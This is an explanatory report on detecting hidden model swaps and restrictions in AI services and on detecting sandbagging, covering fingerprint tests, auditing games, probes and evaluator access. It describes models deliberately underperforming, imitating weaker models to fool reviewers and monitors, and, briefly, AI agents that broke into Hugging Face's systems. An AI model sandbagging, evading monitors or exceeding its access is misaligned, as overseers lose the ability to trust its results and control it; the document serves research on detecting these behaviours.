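A model's answers to obscure factual questions can help identify it, even when they are wrong. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, asked official models for numerical facts near the limit of their knowledge and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. For example, one model might always give the same wrong length for a minor river, while other models give different lengths. The tester puts these questions to a reseller and counts the answers that differ from the official model's. The reseller fails if its answers differ from the official model's significantly more often than the official model's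 own answers differ when the questions are repeated.

Fang and colleagues detected all 155 swaps in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price range, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where no model had been swapped. They then flagged 7 of 28 services sold by real resellers, including six advertised as Claude. On one platform, the model sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the official answers 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the official model. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version was flagged on five platforms and the more expensive version on one, which is consistent with some resellers cutting costs.

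*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models by the tools they choose. Companies increasingly use models to operate other software, and some services return only the model's instruction to a tool, with no text to analyse. The researchers offered each model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and recorded its choices. With 20 kinds of task and 50 attempts at each, they could tell apart all 630 pairs among 36 models, and they had no false alarms when they compared a model with itself.

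### When honest providers fail

A test's false-alarm rate is accurate only if an honest service matches the reference in every respect, including its system prompt (the instructions a provider adds to each request). Providers change these prompts for ordinary reasons, such as making a customer-service assistant polite.

Wang and colleagues kept five models unchanged and varied only the system prompt, so every time a test flagged a model as changed, it was a false positive. They also tried the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which uses the reference model's token probabilities to score the service's answers.

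| Test | A single space added | "You are a helpful assistant." | About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers (Gao and colleagues) | 3 of 5 failed | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Rank-based test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tool choices (Wang and colleagues) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

All three tests were designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time. In practice, the test of whole answers did so 67% of the time, the rank-based test 53% and the tool test 7%. The tool test probably did better because a small change in wording rarely makes a model pick Outlook over Gmail.

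Fang and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied system prompts, randomness and added reference material. The test of whole answers wrongly failed 29 of 30 honest cases, while their own test failed none. But the whole-answer test failed four of five cases even without a role prompt, so system prompts can't be the only cause.

Both teams were comparing older tests with their own, so they had an incentive to make the older ones look bad. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reported the weakness in their own test. They ask a model to choose among letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it makes each choice. With 250 requests, they detected most model swaps, but an unchanged model could also fail if its configuration had changed. They acknowledge that the result alone can't distinguish a swapped model from an added tool or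 some other change to the service.

These false accusations could be common. Wang and colleagues checked 75 services on OpenRouter and found that 44% did not follow the model's official template for formatting requests, in some cases because the provider had added a hidden system prompt. Someone who ran a sensitive test on all 75 could therefore accuse many honest companies.

Making a test less sensitive to system prompts can make it worse at detecting restrictions. If adding a polite greeting to the prompt doesn't change the test's result, adding an instruction to give less useful help may not change it either. Anthropic listed changed prompts among the possible methods for its hidden limits on AI-development work.

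### Asking the provider for proof

A provider willing to cooperate could offer much better evidence. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. The commitment keeps the weights secret but prevents the provider from later claiming to have promised a different model.

While answering each request, the provider records the scores the model used to choose each token and sends the user a commitment to that record. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals itself and requires the provider to prove how far the scores recorded for the auditor's requests are from those the promised model would produce with full-precision arithmetic. A cheaper model or less precise arithmetic causes larger differences than ordinary rounding does.

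In a prototype with open models, record-keeping slowed the service by no more than about 1%. Proving an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, so proofs were practical only for a small sample of answers. Depending on the model and the questions, auditing a single request detected less precise arithmetic 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, and a smaller substitute model at least 42% of the time. Extrapolating from a few thousand requests, Guo and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 100,000 honestly served requests would trigger a false alarm.

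The tests make very different demands:

| What the tester compares | Requests per check | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | About 250 | The published weights, or earlier answers from the same service |
| Token probabilities | 24 in live monitoring, each for one token | A service that reveals probabilities |
| Answers to nearly tied prompts | 15 | Earlier answers from the same service |
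| Obscure facts | 105 to 681 questions | The official service |
| Tool choices | 1,000 | A trusted copy of the model, or the official service |
| Proofs of computation | About 3,000 | The provider's full cooperation |

Proofs would not expose every restriction, even with full cooperation. If a developer filtered virology out of the training data and then committed to the resulting model, it could prove that it was running that model, but the proof would not show that the model was unrestricted.

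### Permanent and selective changes

If a developer retrained a deployed model to know less virology, these tests might detect the change even if they included no questions about viruses. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming and found that its continuations of Wikipedia passages also changed detectably. Training on one subject usually alters weights that the model uses for many others. The tests wouldn't show which subject was affected, but the tester could then run benchmarks in several fields to find out.

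In the experiments on token probabilities, training with LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, was hard to detect with every method. One training step with LoRA changed a small model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Anthropic listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning as another possible method for its hidden limits, but a limit strong enough to matter would probably require a much larger change than one step produces.

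Selective restrictions are a more serious problem. A request containing just the letter "x" or a choice between email tools would almost certainly not have triggered Anthropic's hidden limits. Fable 5 could have passed these tests every hour while giving weakened answers to an engineer working on training infrastructure.

The test based on obscure facts can also miss refusals. Fang and colleagues leave out missing and unreadable answers when they calculate the disagreement rate, so a model could refuse every virology question without looking any different. If a restriction made the official model repeat the same wrong answer, that answer could become part of the fingerprint used to identify the model. This is reasonable for catching dishonest resellers, since a service that runs the official model should reproduce its mistakes, but it makes the test unsuitable for finding mistakes that the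 developer introduced.

The rank-based paper warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary-looking questions and replacing them often. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, the small model passed on the tasks it had practised but failed on new ones. New questions about email or rivers wouldn't reveal a restriction limited to virology, so the tester also has to ask about virology.

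### How many requests would it take?

Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of requests, because cheating less often would save it little money. This is reasonable for a reseller cutting costs, but a developer that restricts one field may want to leave nearly all other requests alone. Guo and colleagues also exclude changes that make the service more expensive to run, though a developer might accept extra costs to prevent misuse.

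If a restriction affects a share f of requests at random, the number needed for a 99% chance of meeting at least one affected answer is:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f)

If a silent change affects 10% of requests, a tester who sends 44 has a 99% chance of triggering it at least once. If it affects 0.03%, Anthropic's estimate for its hidden limits, the tester needs about 15,000 requests for the same chance. Sending that many short questions is affordable, but the tester also has to recognise the affected answer among thousands of normal ones.

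Proofs of computation would make affected answers easier to recognize, but not by enough if only 0.03% of requests are affected. Suppose an audit exposes an affected answer 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues calculate that if the provider misbehaves on 10% of requests, auditing about 3,000 requests would give a 95% chance of at least one detection. If it misbehaves on 0.03%, the same formula gives about a million requests. Auditing that many would produce about three real detections and, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about ten false ones.

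Without proofs, the tester might look for a drop in the average score. Suppose an unrestricted model completes 80% of a set of tasks, and the restricted version completes 60% of the tasks that trigger the limit. The last column of the table below shows the approximate number of tasks each model would need to attempt to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Share of requests affected | Requests for a 99% chance of meeting one | Tasks per model to detect the lower average |
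|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 80 |
| 10% | 44 | 6,500 |
| 0.03% | 15,000 | 700 million |

The last column grows quickly because the unaffected tasks dilute the difference in the average. Halving the share of affected tasks doubles the number of requests needed to encounter one, but quadruples the number needed to detect the lower average.

Testers can do much better when a single answer can reveal the substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers or strings and look for replies that the reference model almost never gives. When another model answered 30% of requests, they detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. This figure covers only pairs of models whose replies differed enough. *SLICE* (2026) describes two prompts on which a pair of models gave almost entirely different replies,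 so even one reply was strong evidence of which model had answered.

With clues this clear, the number of requests needed to detect a substitution grows roughly in proportion to its rarity. But Anthropic's hidden limits did not pass requests to a different model, and a weakened answer from the same model may have no such clue. It could look like any other mediocre answer. Even for complete swaps, 0.03% is far below the rates in the published experiments. Fang and colleagues could detect a substitute 95% of the time only when it answered at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a service could send 60% of requests to a smaller model and still pass.

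The affected traffic was also concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so one tester's requests would not be a random sample of everyone's. A university department that never asked about building language models could send a million requests and receive no restricted answers. Investigators who picked organisations at random would need at least 4,600 for a 99% chance of including an affected one.

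A tester who suspects a particular subject can improve the odds of detection by concentrating questions on it. If 30% of carefully chosen questions about training infrastructure triggered a limit, 13 questions would give a 99% chance of triggering it at least once. With the same 80% and 60% success rates as before, the tester could detect the lower average with about 770 tasks per model. Writing and grading that many difficult engineering tasks would be expensive. A well-funded laboratory could do it, but would still need an unrestricted model for comparison.

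### The missing reference

Customers can check a reseller's service against the developer's official one, but they have no similar reference for checking the official service itself. If both services provide the same restricted model, the reseller will pass the comparison.

Downloadable weights help testers detect only changes made after the weights were released. A tester could check whether a hosting company runs OpenAI's gpt-oss unaltered, but the official weights already reflect the filtering of the model's training data. For Fable 5, the obvious model to compare against would be Mythos 5, but most outsiders can't use it.

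Earlier answers from the same service are easier to obtain, if someone recorded them before the restriction began. Anthropic's hidden limits were active from the day it released Fable 5, so outsiders had no earlier, unrestricted version to record. Two customers could also send identical requests and compare the answers, if their contracts allow it. A consistent difference would be evidence that the service treats their accounts differently, but the comparison would not reveal a restriction that applies equally to everyone.

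## Can a test distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one?

A chatbot that does badly at virology may never have learned the subject, or it may have learned it but not show it in its answers. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because testers have to measure it against the model's real ability, which they may not know.

Most research on this problem is about models that might underperform in safety tests. It also applies to developers' restrictions, because the answers may look the same whether the model or its developer caused the underperformance.

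### Models that give wrong answers on instruction

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could score low on chosen dangerous subjects while staying competent in others. In one experiment, described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. Because the model was following an instruction, the result shows that models can underperform selectively, but not that they tend to do so without being told.

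In a small 2026 replication, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini received the same instruction. Their scores on two tests of general knowledge and common sense changed by at most about four points. The table shows how far their accuracy fell on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

| Subject | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 points | More than 25 points |
| Chemistry | 31 points | More than 25 points |
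| Cybersecurity | 7 points | 8 points |

Sonnet 5 refused more than half of the biology questions, and the scores leave out refusals. The questions it did answer may have been so harmless that the instruction didn't apply to them, so we can't conclude from the scores that Sonnet 5 mostly ignored the instruction in biology.

GPT-5.4 Mini answered all but one of the 3,663 WMDP questions, so its results are easier to interpret than those of a stronger OpenAI model, which refused so early in some tests that its scores would have meant very little.

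### The auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could identify the underperforming models without being told. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, and a "blue team" of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The red team had trained two of the models to imitate a smaller, weaker one. A secret password restored their full performance, so a referee could confirm that they still had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd, harmless habits, such as sometimes switching languages while reasoning, to confuse the blue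 team. The tasks included general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, noughts and crosses, and hacking exercises.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activations. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train them. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model no more than 50%.

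| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly before training them and two afterwards. Before training, it caught Oak, one of the two sandbagging models, but it wrongly accused all three honest models and was confident that Cedar, the other sandbagging model, was the only one anyone should deploy. After training, it caught Cedar but cleared Oak, and it still accused two honest models.

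Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 of the five models right on average, but it would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so a game with five models can't give a reliable error rate. The blue team probably exaggerated its estimates too, since the rules rewarded confidence. The reasons for its mistakes are therefore more useful than its score.

### Why questioning failed

The blue team relied mainly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It tried at least sixteen system prompts to see whether any raised a model's score suspiciously. Many did, but honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes after a prompt that had nothing to do with the task. The method had one success, an eight-point rise for Oak on the hacking exercises.

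Reading the answers didn't work well either. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which closely resembled those of the weaker model it imitated. An AI agent reviewing transcripts for the team flagged Baobab, an honest model, as possibly controlling its score because it got almost exactly half of the science questions right (49.9%).

Yew was a copy of the weak model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that made it look bigger but did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. A customer who assumes that an expensive new model must be good at chemistry could misjudge it in the same way.

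In an earlier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, black-box methods caught one of two sandbagging models with no false alarms, so these methods may still catch clumsy underperformance.

### Why one worked example can reveal so much

The most successful method was to train a model on one correct solution to a task and then test it on the task's other problems. A single solution contains very little of a subject, so if the model's score rises sharply, it probably had most of the knowledge already.

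This training fully restored the sandbagging models' performance. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so the team would have been right to conclude that Oak was underperforming but would have greatly overestimated by how much.

Honest models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. Most models also became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after one example, because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves.

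Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it to detect sandbagging. A safety tester may only need to know the most a model can do, not why it scored low before. Someone investigating whether a developer weakened the model needs to know why the earlier score was low, and an improvement after training doesn't show that.

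The example also has to come from the right field. Training Cedar on one subject usually improved its performance in others, because it was underperforming almost everywhere. Oak was underperforming only at hacking, and training it on general reasoning or programming did not improve its hacking. Similarly, an investigator who suspected a restriction in virology would learn little by training the model on chemistry.

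The models may have been easier to unlock than real sandbagging models would be, because the red team had built in a password. Also, both sandbagging models started from the same Llama model, so other models might respond differently.

The game's rules allowed honest models to score at most five points below the models they were made from. The researchers explain that they couldn't reliably confirm that a model had lost an ability, so they couldn't be sure that a more heavily weakened model was honest.

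### How often do reviewers notice?

Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* describes a 2025 study of AI reviewers. Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform on 16 machine-learning tasks without making it obvious. Other Claude models read the record of the work and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 10.

The AI reviewers noticed very few of the successful attempts to underperform when Anthropic limited false alarms to a practical level, around 5% of honest work. Claude 3 Sonnet often missed problems that were quite obvious in the code. Anthropic thought human reviewers would have noticed the underperformance, but the study gives no human detection rate. The AI reviewers also didn't see how well the finished work scored, which an ordinary customer often could. All the models are now old, so current ones may be better at both underperforming and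 noticing it.

Reviewers seem to spot deliberate underperformance better when they can read a model's reasoning as well as its answers. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which an AI reviewer checked the reasoning of models that had been told to underperform. The reviewer missed 2–6% of their successful attempts to do so when the models didn't know about the reviewer, and 16–36% when they did.

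### A limit on what behaviour can show

Cedar succeeded, but Mahran proves that no test of a model's behaviour, however good, can catch a model that imitates a weaker one exactly.

The proof treats a model's reply to an input s as the result of two steps. First, the model perceives the input in some way, P(s), and then it turns that perception into a reply, E(P(s)). Suppose a strong model B can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model C can tell apart. B's perception then contains everything needed to work out C's, so there is some function h for which:

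P_C(s) = h(P_B(s))

B could therefore give the same reply as C to every input by outputting E_C(h(P_B(s))). Similarly, a chess grandmaster could play the moves a particular club player would have chosen, and nobody could tell the two apart from the moves alone.

A test obviously can't distinguish between models that behave identically. The proof adds that a model with finer perception can always, in principle, behave like the weaker one. A harder test doesn't help, because an exact imitator fails the hard questions too.

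The assumptions are demanding, however:

- Each reply depends only on the current input, and the model doesn't remember earlier questions. If replies are partly random, the random choice counts as part of the input.
- The strong model notices every difference between inputs that the weaker model notices.
- It knows how the weaker model would respond and can work out that response for every input.
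- The tester sees only the replies and doesn't alter the model. Training the model or adding noise to its weights creates a different model, which the proof doesn't cover.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that any real model could find it or carry it out. Cedar was an imperfect imitation, but close enough to fool the blue team.

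A good test performance is evidence that a model has an ability, but a poor one can't prove that the model lacks it unless the tester assumes that the model is cooperating. A developer who says a model can't help with a dangerous task therefore needs more evidence than a low test score.

### Why imperfect imitation leaves traces

To look naturally weak, a model has to miss the right number of questions, choose plausible ones to miss, and make the kinds of mistakes a weaker model would make. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) artificially lowered a small model's performance and compared it with a naturally weaker model from the same family. They found that controlling the score was much easier than imitating the weaker model's mistakes.

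On multiple-choice questions, the altered model favoured one answer letter. When the two models had the same accuracy, the altered model chose its most common letter 46% of the time, compared with 27% for the naturally weak model. At the lowest scores, up to 97% of its new errors were on a single letter. The altered model also missed more of the easy questions than the naturally weak model and got more of the hard ones right.

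Other kinds of error looked natural. People sorted the altered and weaker models' reasoning mistakes into categories, such as calculation errors and misunderstood questions, and found the same mix in both. The two models also made similar mistakes in using software tools. Gan and colleagues add that someone who knows about the letter test can get past it, so a normal pattern of letters doesn't show that a model is doing its best.

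A score far below the level of guessing can also reveal a hidden ability, because a model needs enough knowledge to avoid the right answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that psychologists already use this principle to detect people who fake memory problems. When Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability, it scored 1.2%.

But this sign is often absent. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions rather than systematically avoid the correct answer. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose one of two positions in about 58% of its answers. These models are very small, so the results are weak evidence about how a leading model would behave.

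### Looking for improbable mistakes

Testers can also check whether a model misses the wrong questions for its level. Item response theory, which examiners developed for human tests, estimates the chance of a correct answer as:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1.5, a model with an ability of 1 has about a 95% chance of getting an easy question (b = −1) right and about an 18% chance on a hard one (b = 2). If the results are independent, the chance that it misses the easy question but gets the hard one right is less than 1%, so many such combinations would be suspicious.

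*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to models told to change their behaviour on selected questions. At a threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught at least 80% of these cases. It needed only the models' answers and some information about each question, which makes it unusually practical for outsiders.

Their experiment measured how cautiously models responded to harmful requests, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect hidden knowledge of virology. The method also works poorly when a model lowers its performance evenly, because that looks like lower ability. For those cases, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare the model's scores with its earlier ones, which outsiders may not have.

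### Why a difference doesn't prove concealment

Even a striking pattern of errors shows only that a model differs from the ones the tester compared it with. Mahran points out that an honest model could, in principle, produce any pattern of behaviour. A tester who treats a pattern as evidence of concealment is therefore assuming something about how honest weak models behave.

That assumption can easily be wrong. Ordinary models sometimes choose answers in certain positions more often, and some give less accurate answers to certain groups of users. A model that learned virology from a handful of advanced papers might answer difficult questions correctly and miss basic ones. Its errors would look improbable even though nobody had restricted it and it was using its full ability.

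Investigators can reduce this risk by including honest models with similarly low scores, as the auditing game did. If a method flags those models as often as the suspected one, it is detecting poor performance, whether or not it is deliberate. Many studies test only whether a method catches known sandbaggers, which can make it look far more useful than it would be in practice.

Proving that a model has a hidden ability wouldn't show whether the developer trained it to underperform or the behaviour was an accidental result of other training. Taylor and colleagues note that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could leave it hidden. This fits the unlearning experiments in which models quickly recovered knowledge that had supposedly been removed.

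### Reading the model's internal activity

Two models that give the same answer may have different internal activations. A probe is a small classifier used to look for patterns in those activations, such as those that usually appear when a model makes a statement it treats as false.

In the auditing game, probes gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tasks and were arguably the best method in the first phase. But they also reacted to some of the harmless habits the red team had added, and they didn't work on Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, so it cleared Cedar.

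Newer probes are better, at least at detecting lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations and tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one was lying. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The denials were worded identically, so nobody could have told them apart from the text alone.

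At those rates, if only one denial in 100 were a lie, about three-quarters of the flagged denials would be honest. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also reports that probes vary between models and often don't transfer from one kind of deception to another.

A lie detector may also be the wrong tool for finding a developer's restriction. A model trained without virology data could give a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, so there would be no lie to detect. There might be no lie either if the developer weakened the model while it was running.

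Investigators can also look for the hidden ability directly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a technique that flagged a sandbagging model from its activations on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so investigators might not need to read many answers. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed the activations of eleven models that had learned to perform well only when given a password. This recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the sandbagged score and the full score.

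To do this, Le and colleagues needed examples of the same model performing at its best, which an outsider who suspects a restriction usually doesn't have. The method also failed on models with circuit breaking, the technique that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material.

Investigators can also add random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise disrupted something that was holding the model back. Mahran reports that Tice and colleagues found significant improvements in all 17 combinations of model and test when the models had been told to underperform. The effect was much weaker in the auditing game. With the best amount of noise, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they weren't, so a small improvement was only weak evidence of sandbagging.

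### What an ordinary customer can use

| Method | What the investigator needs | Available to customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying different prompts and reading the answers | Access to the service | Yes |
| Looking for unusual patterns of error | Access to the service and results from comparable models | Yes, unless refusals leave too few answers |
| Comparing with earlier scores | Records from before the suspected change | Only if someone kept them |
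| Reading the model's reasoning | The full written reasoning | Only if the company shows it |
| Training on a worked example | Permission and tools to train the model | Usually not |
| Probes, changes to activations and added noise | The weights or access to the model's internal activity | Only for downloadable models |

Researchers can use all of these methods on a downloadable model such as gpt-oss. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can already bring out hidden abilities through further training, so the newer ways of changing activations mostly help researchers understand where an ability is held back.

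Customers of Fable 5 can mostly use only the first two methods. An outside evaluator with a helpful-only version could at least rule out trained refusals as the cause of a low score.

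## What access and disclosure do outside checks depend on?

Only a developer can provide a helpful-only version of its commercial model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on AI companies voluntarily working with outsiders. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, also says companies have given pre-release access voluntarily. A company suspected of weakening a model therefore usually controls the evidence that could settle the question.

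### What a customer account leaves out

Evaluators most need a version of the model without the suspected restriction. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, but they may also get a helpful-only model, its full reasoning and a way to turn off the classifiers. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, some internal activity and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data. White-box access lets them examine and change everything inside the model.

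Much of the access and disclosure that would expose a restriction falls in the shallowest category. Turning off the classifiers would show how much of a low virology score comes from blocked questions, and testing a helpful-only model would show how much comes from trained refusals. Neither would restore knowledge that the developer had filtered out of the training data, so to identify the effect of filtering, evaluators need to know what the developer removed. Charnock and colleagues count a list of excluded topics and websites as minimal disclosure, and an estimate of how much dual-use material got past the filters as fuller disclosure.

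Evaluators also have to test the restricted version, since that is the one people use. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score measured without classifiers describes a model the public can't use, and that a score measured with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the settings. Publishing both scores, with the test date, would show how much ability the restriction withheld at that time.

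Evaluators would need far fewer test questions if they knew which answers a restriction had affected. Suppose 30% of questions trigger a hidden limit that lowers the success rate on them from 80% to 60%. An evaluator would need about 770 questions per model to detect the drop. With a log of the affected answers, about 270 would be enough, because the evaluator could compare the models on only the 80 or so questions that triggered the limit.

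Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that the hidden limits on Fable 5 stopped outsiders from credibly testing its ability to do AI research. Anthropic's view was that the model wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers. An outsider who tested this and got a low score couldn't have known whether the model lacked the ability or the limits had hidden it. Now that the limits are visible, evaluators can see when Opus has taken over, but they still can't measure what Fable would have done.

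### Who has had deeper access

Some evaluators have had much more access than a customer gets, usually for a short time and a narrow purpose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, have both tested model variants without refusals or other safeguards. The table shows three other arrangements.

| Evaluators | What they examined | Time | Main limits |
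|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | Less than a week | Little time to design or repeat tests |
| METR | Part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, March 2026 | Three weeks | One evaluator |
| METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group | OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | Three researchers, who couldn't query the main model involved |

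The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. An evaluator who gets an odd chemistry result on the fourth day of a one-week visit may not have time to find the cause.

The terms of an outside check can matter as much as the time allowed for it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the investigators at OpenAI could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A company could use such a right to protect a trade secret or to remove an embarrassing finding.

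None of the arrangements in the table was designed to detect whether a developer had weakened a model in one science, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests why inside access could help. METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify its agents' activity, which made the company much less likely to monitor that activity. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. A mistake in the software that chooses which customer requests to restrict could be just as hard to see from outside.

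Evaluators also have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' privacy. If a developer sees the test questions, it could train its next model on them and make the test useless. The ARC Prize Foundation withheld its private questions from Fable 5 for fear of exposing them.

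### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they believe match the standards in the EU code. The first gives black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. The second, for large jumps in capability, gives grey-box access and substantial information. The third gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results.

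Developers have good reasons to be cautious about granting deeper levels of access. Evaluators could use token probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and a leaked report on a classifier's weaknesses could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging their activity.

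*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. It recommends that evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of employees who do comparable work. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would note any redaction that affected their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

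When evaluators work on site, the company doesn't have to send sensitive material over the internet, which can make some security problems easier to handle. But trade secrets can be harder to protect, since evaluators may overhear conversations about unrelated projects. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate workspaces, company-owned devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners have to wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised.

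Companies also worry about lawsuits. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order a company to hand over an evaluator's notes. While assessments remain voluntary, companies that invite evaluators in take a legal risk that more secretive competitors avoid.

Even a permanent team might miss a restriction in chemistry. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how companies monitor their own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models behave as intended. That list doesn't include what customers can get from a model. An embedded team would be in a good position to investigate this because it could ask the people who filtered the training data, but its assignment would have to include the question.

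More access doesn't always help. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit with different amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access when measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for catching a developer that had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They didn't test for restrictions in one scientific field, where turning off the classifiers might be more useful than seeing the model's activations in detail.

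### Is the tested model the one people use?

Even if evaluators have full access to a model, the company can change its classifiers after they test it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could connect published test results to the models that companies were running. It covered nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services.

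The main scorecard had 29 questions on subjects such as version names, release notes and safety tests, with a maximum score of 37. The nine companies averaged 16.4. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Use versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Guarantee in their documentation that a named version won't change | 5 of 9 |
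| Flag safety-related changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact version they tested | 1 of 9, and only partly |
| Let outsiders verify that the tested model is the one in use | 0 of 9 |

A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A chemist who used that name in a program and got worse answers after a year might have been using a different model without knowing it.

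Anthropic was the only company that named the exact version it tested. But some of its dangerous-capability results were the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards, so not all of its results describe the model that customers received.

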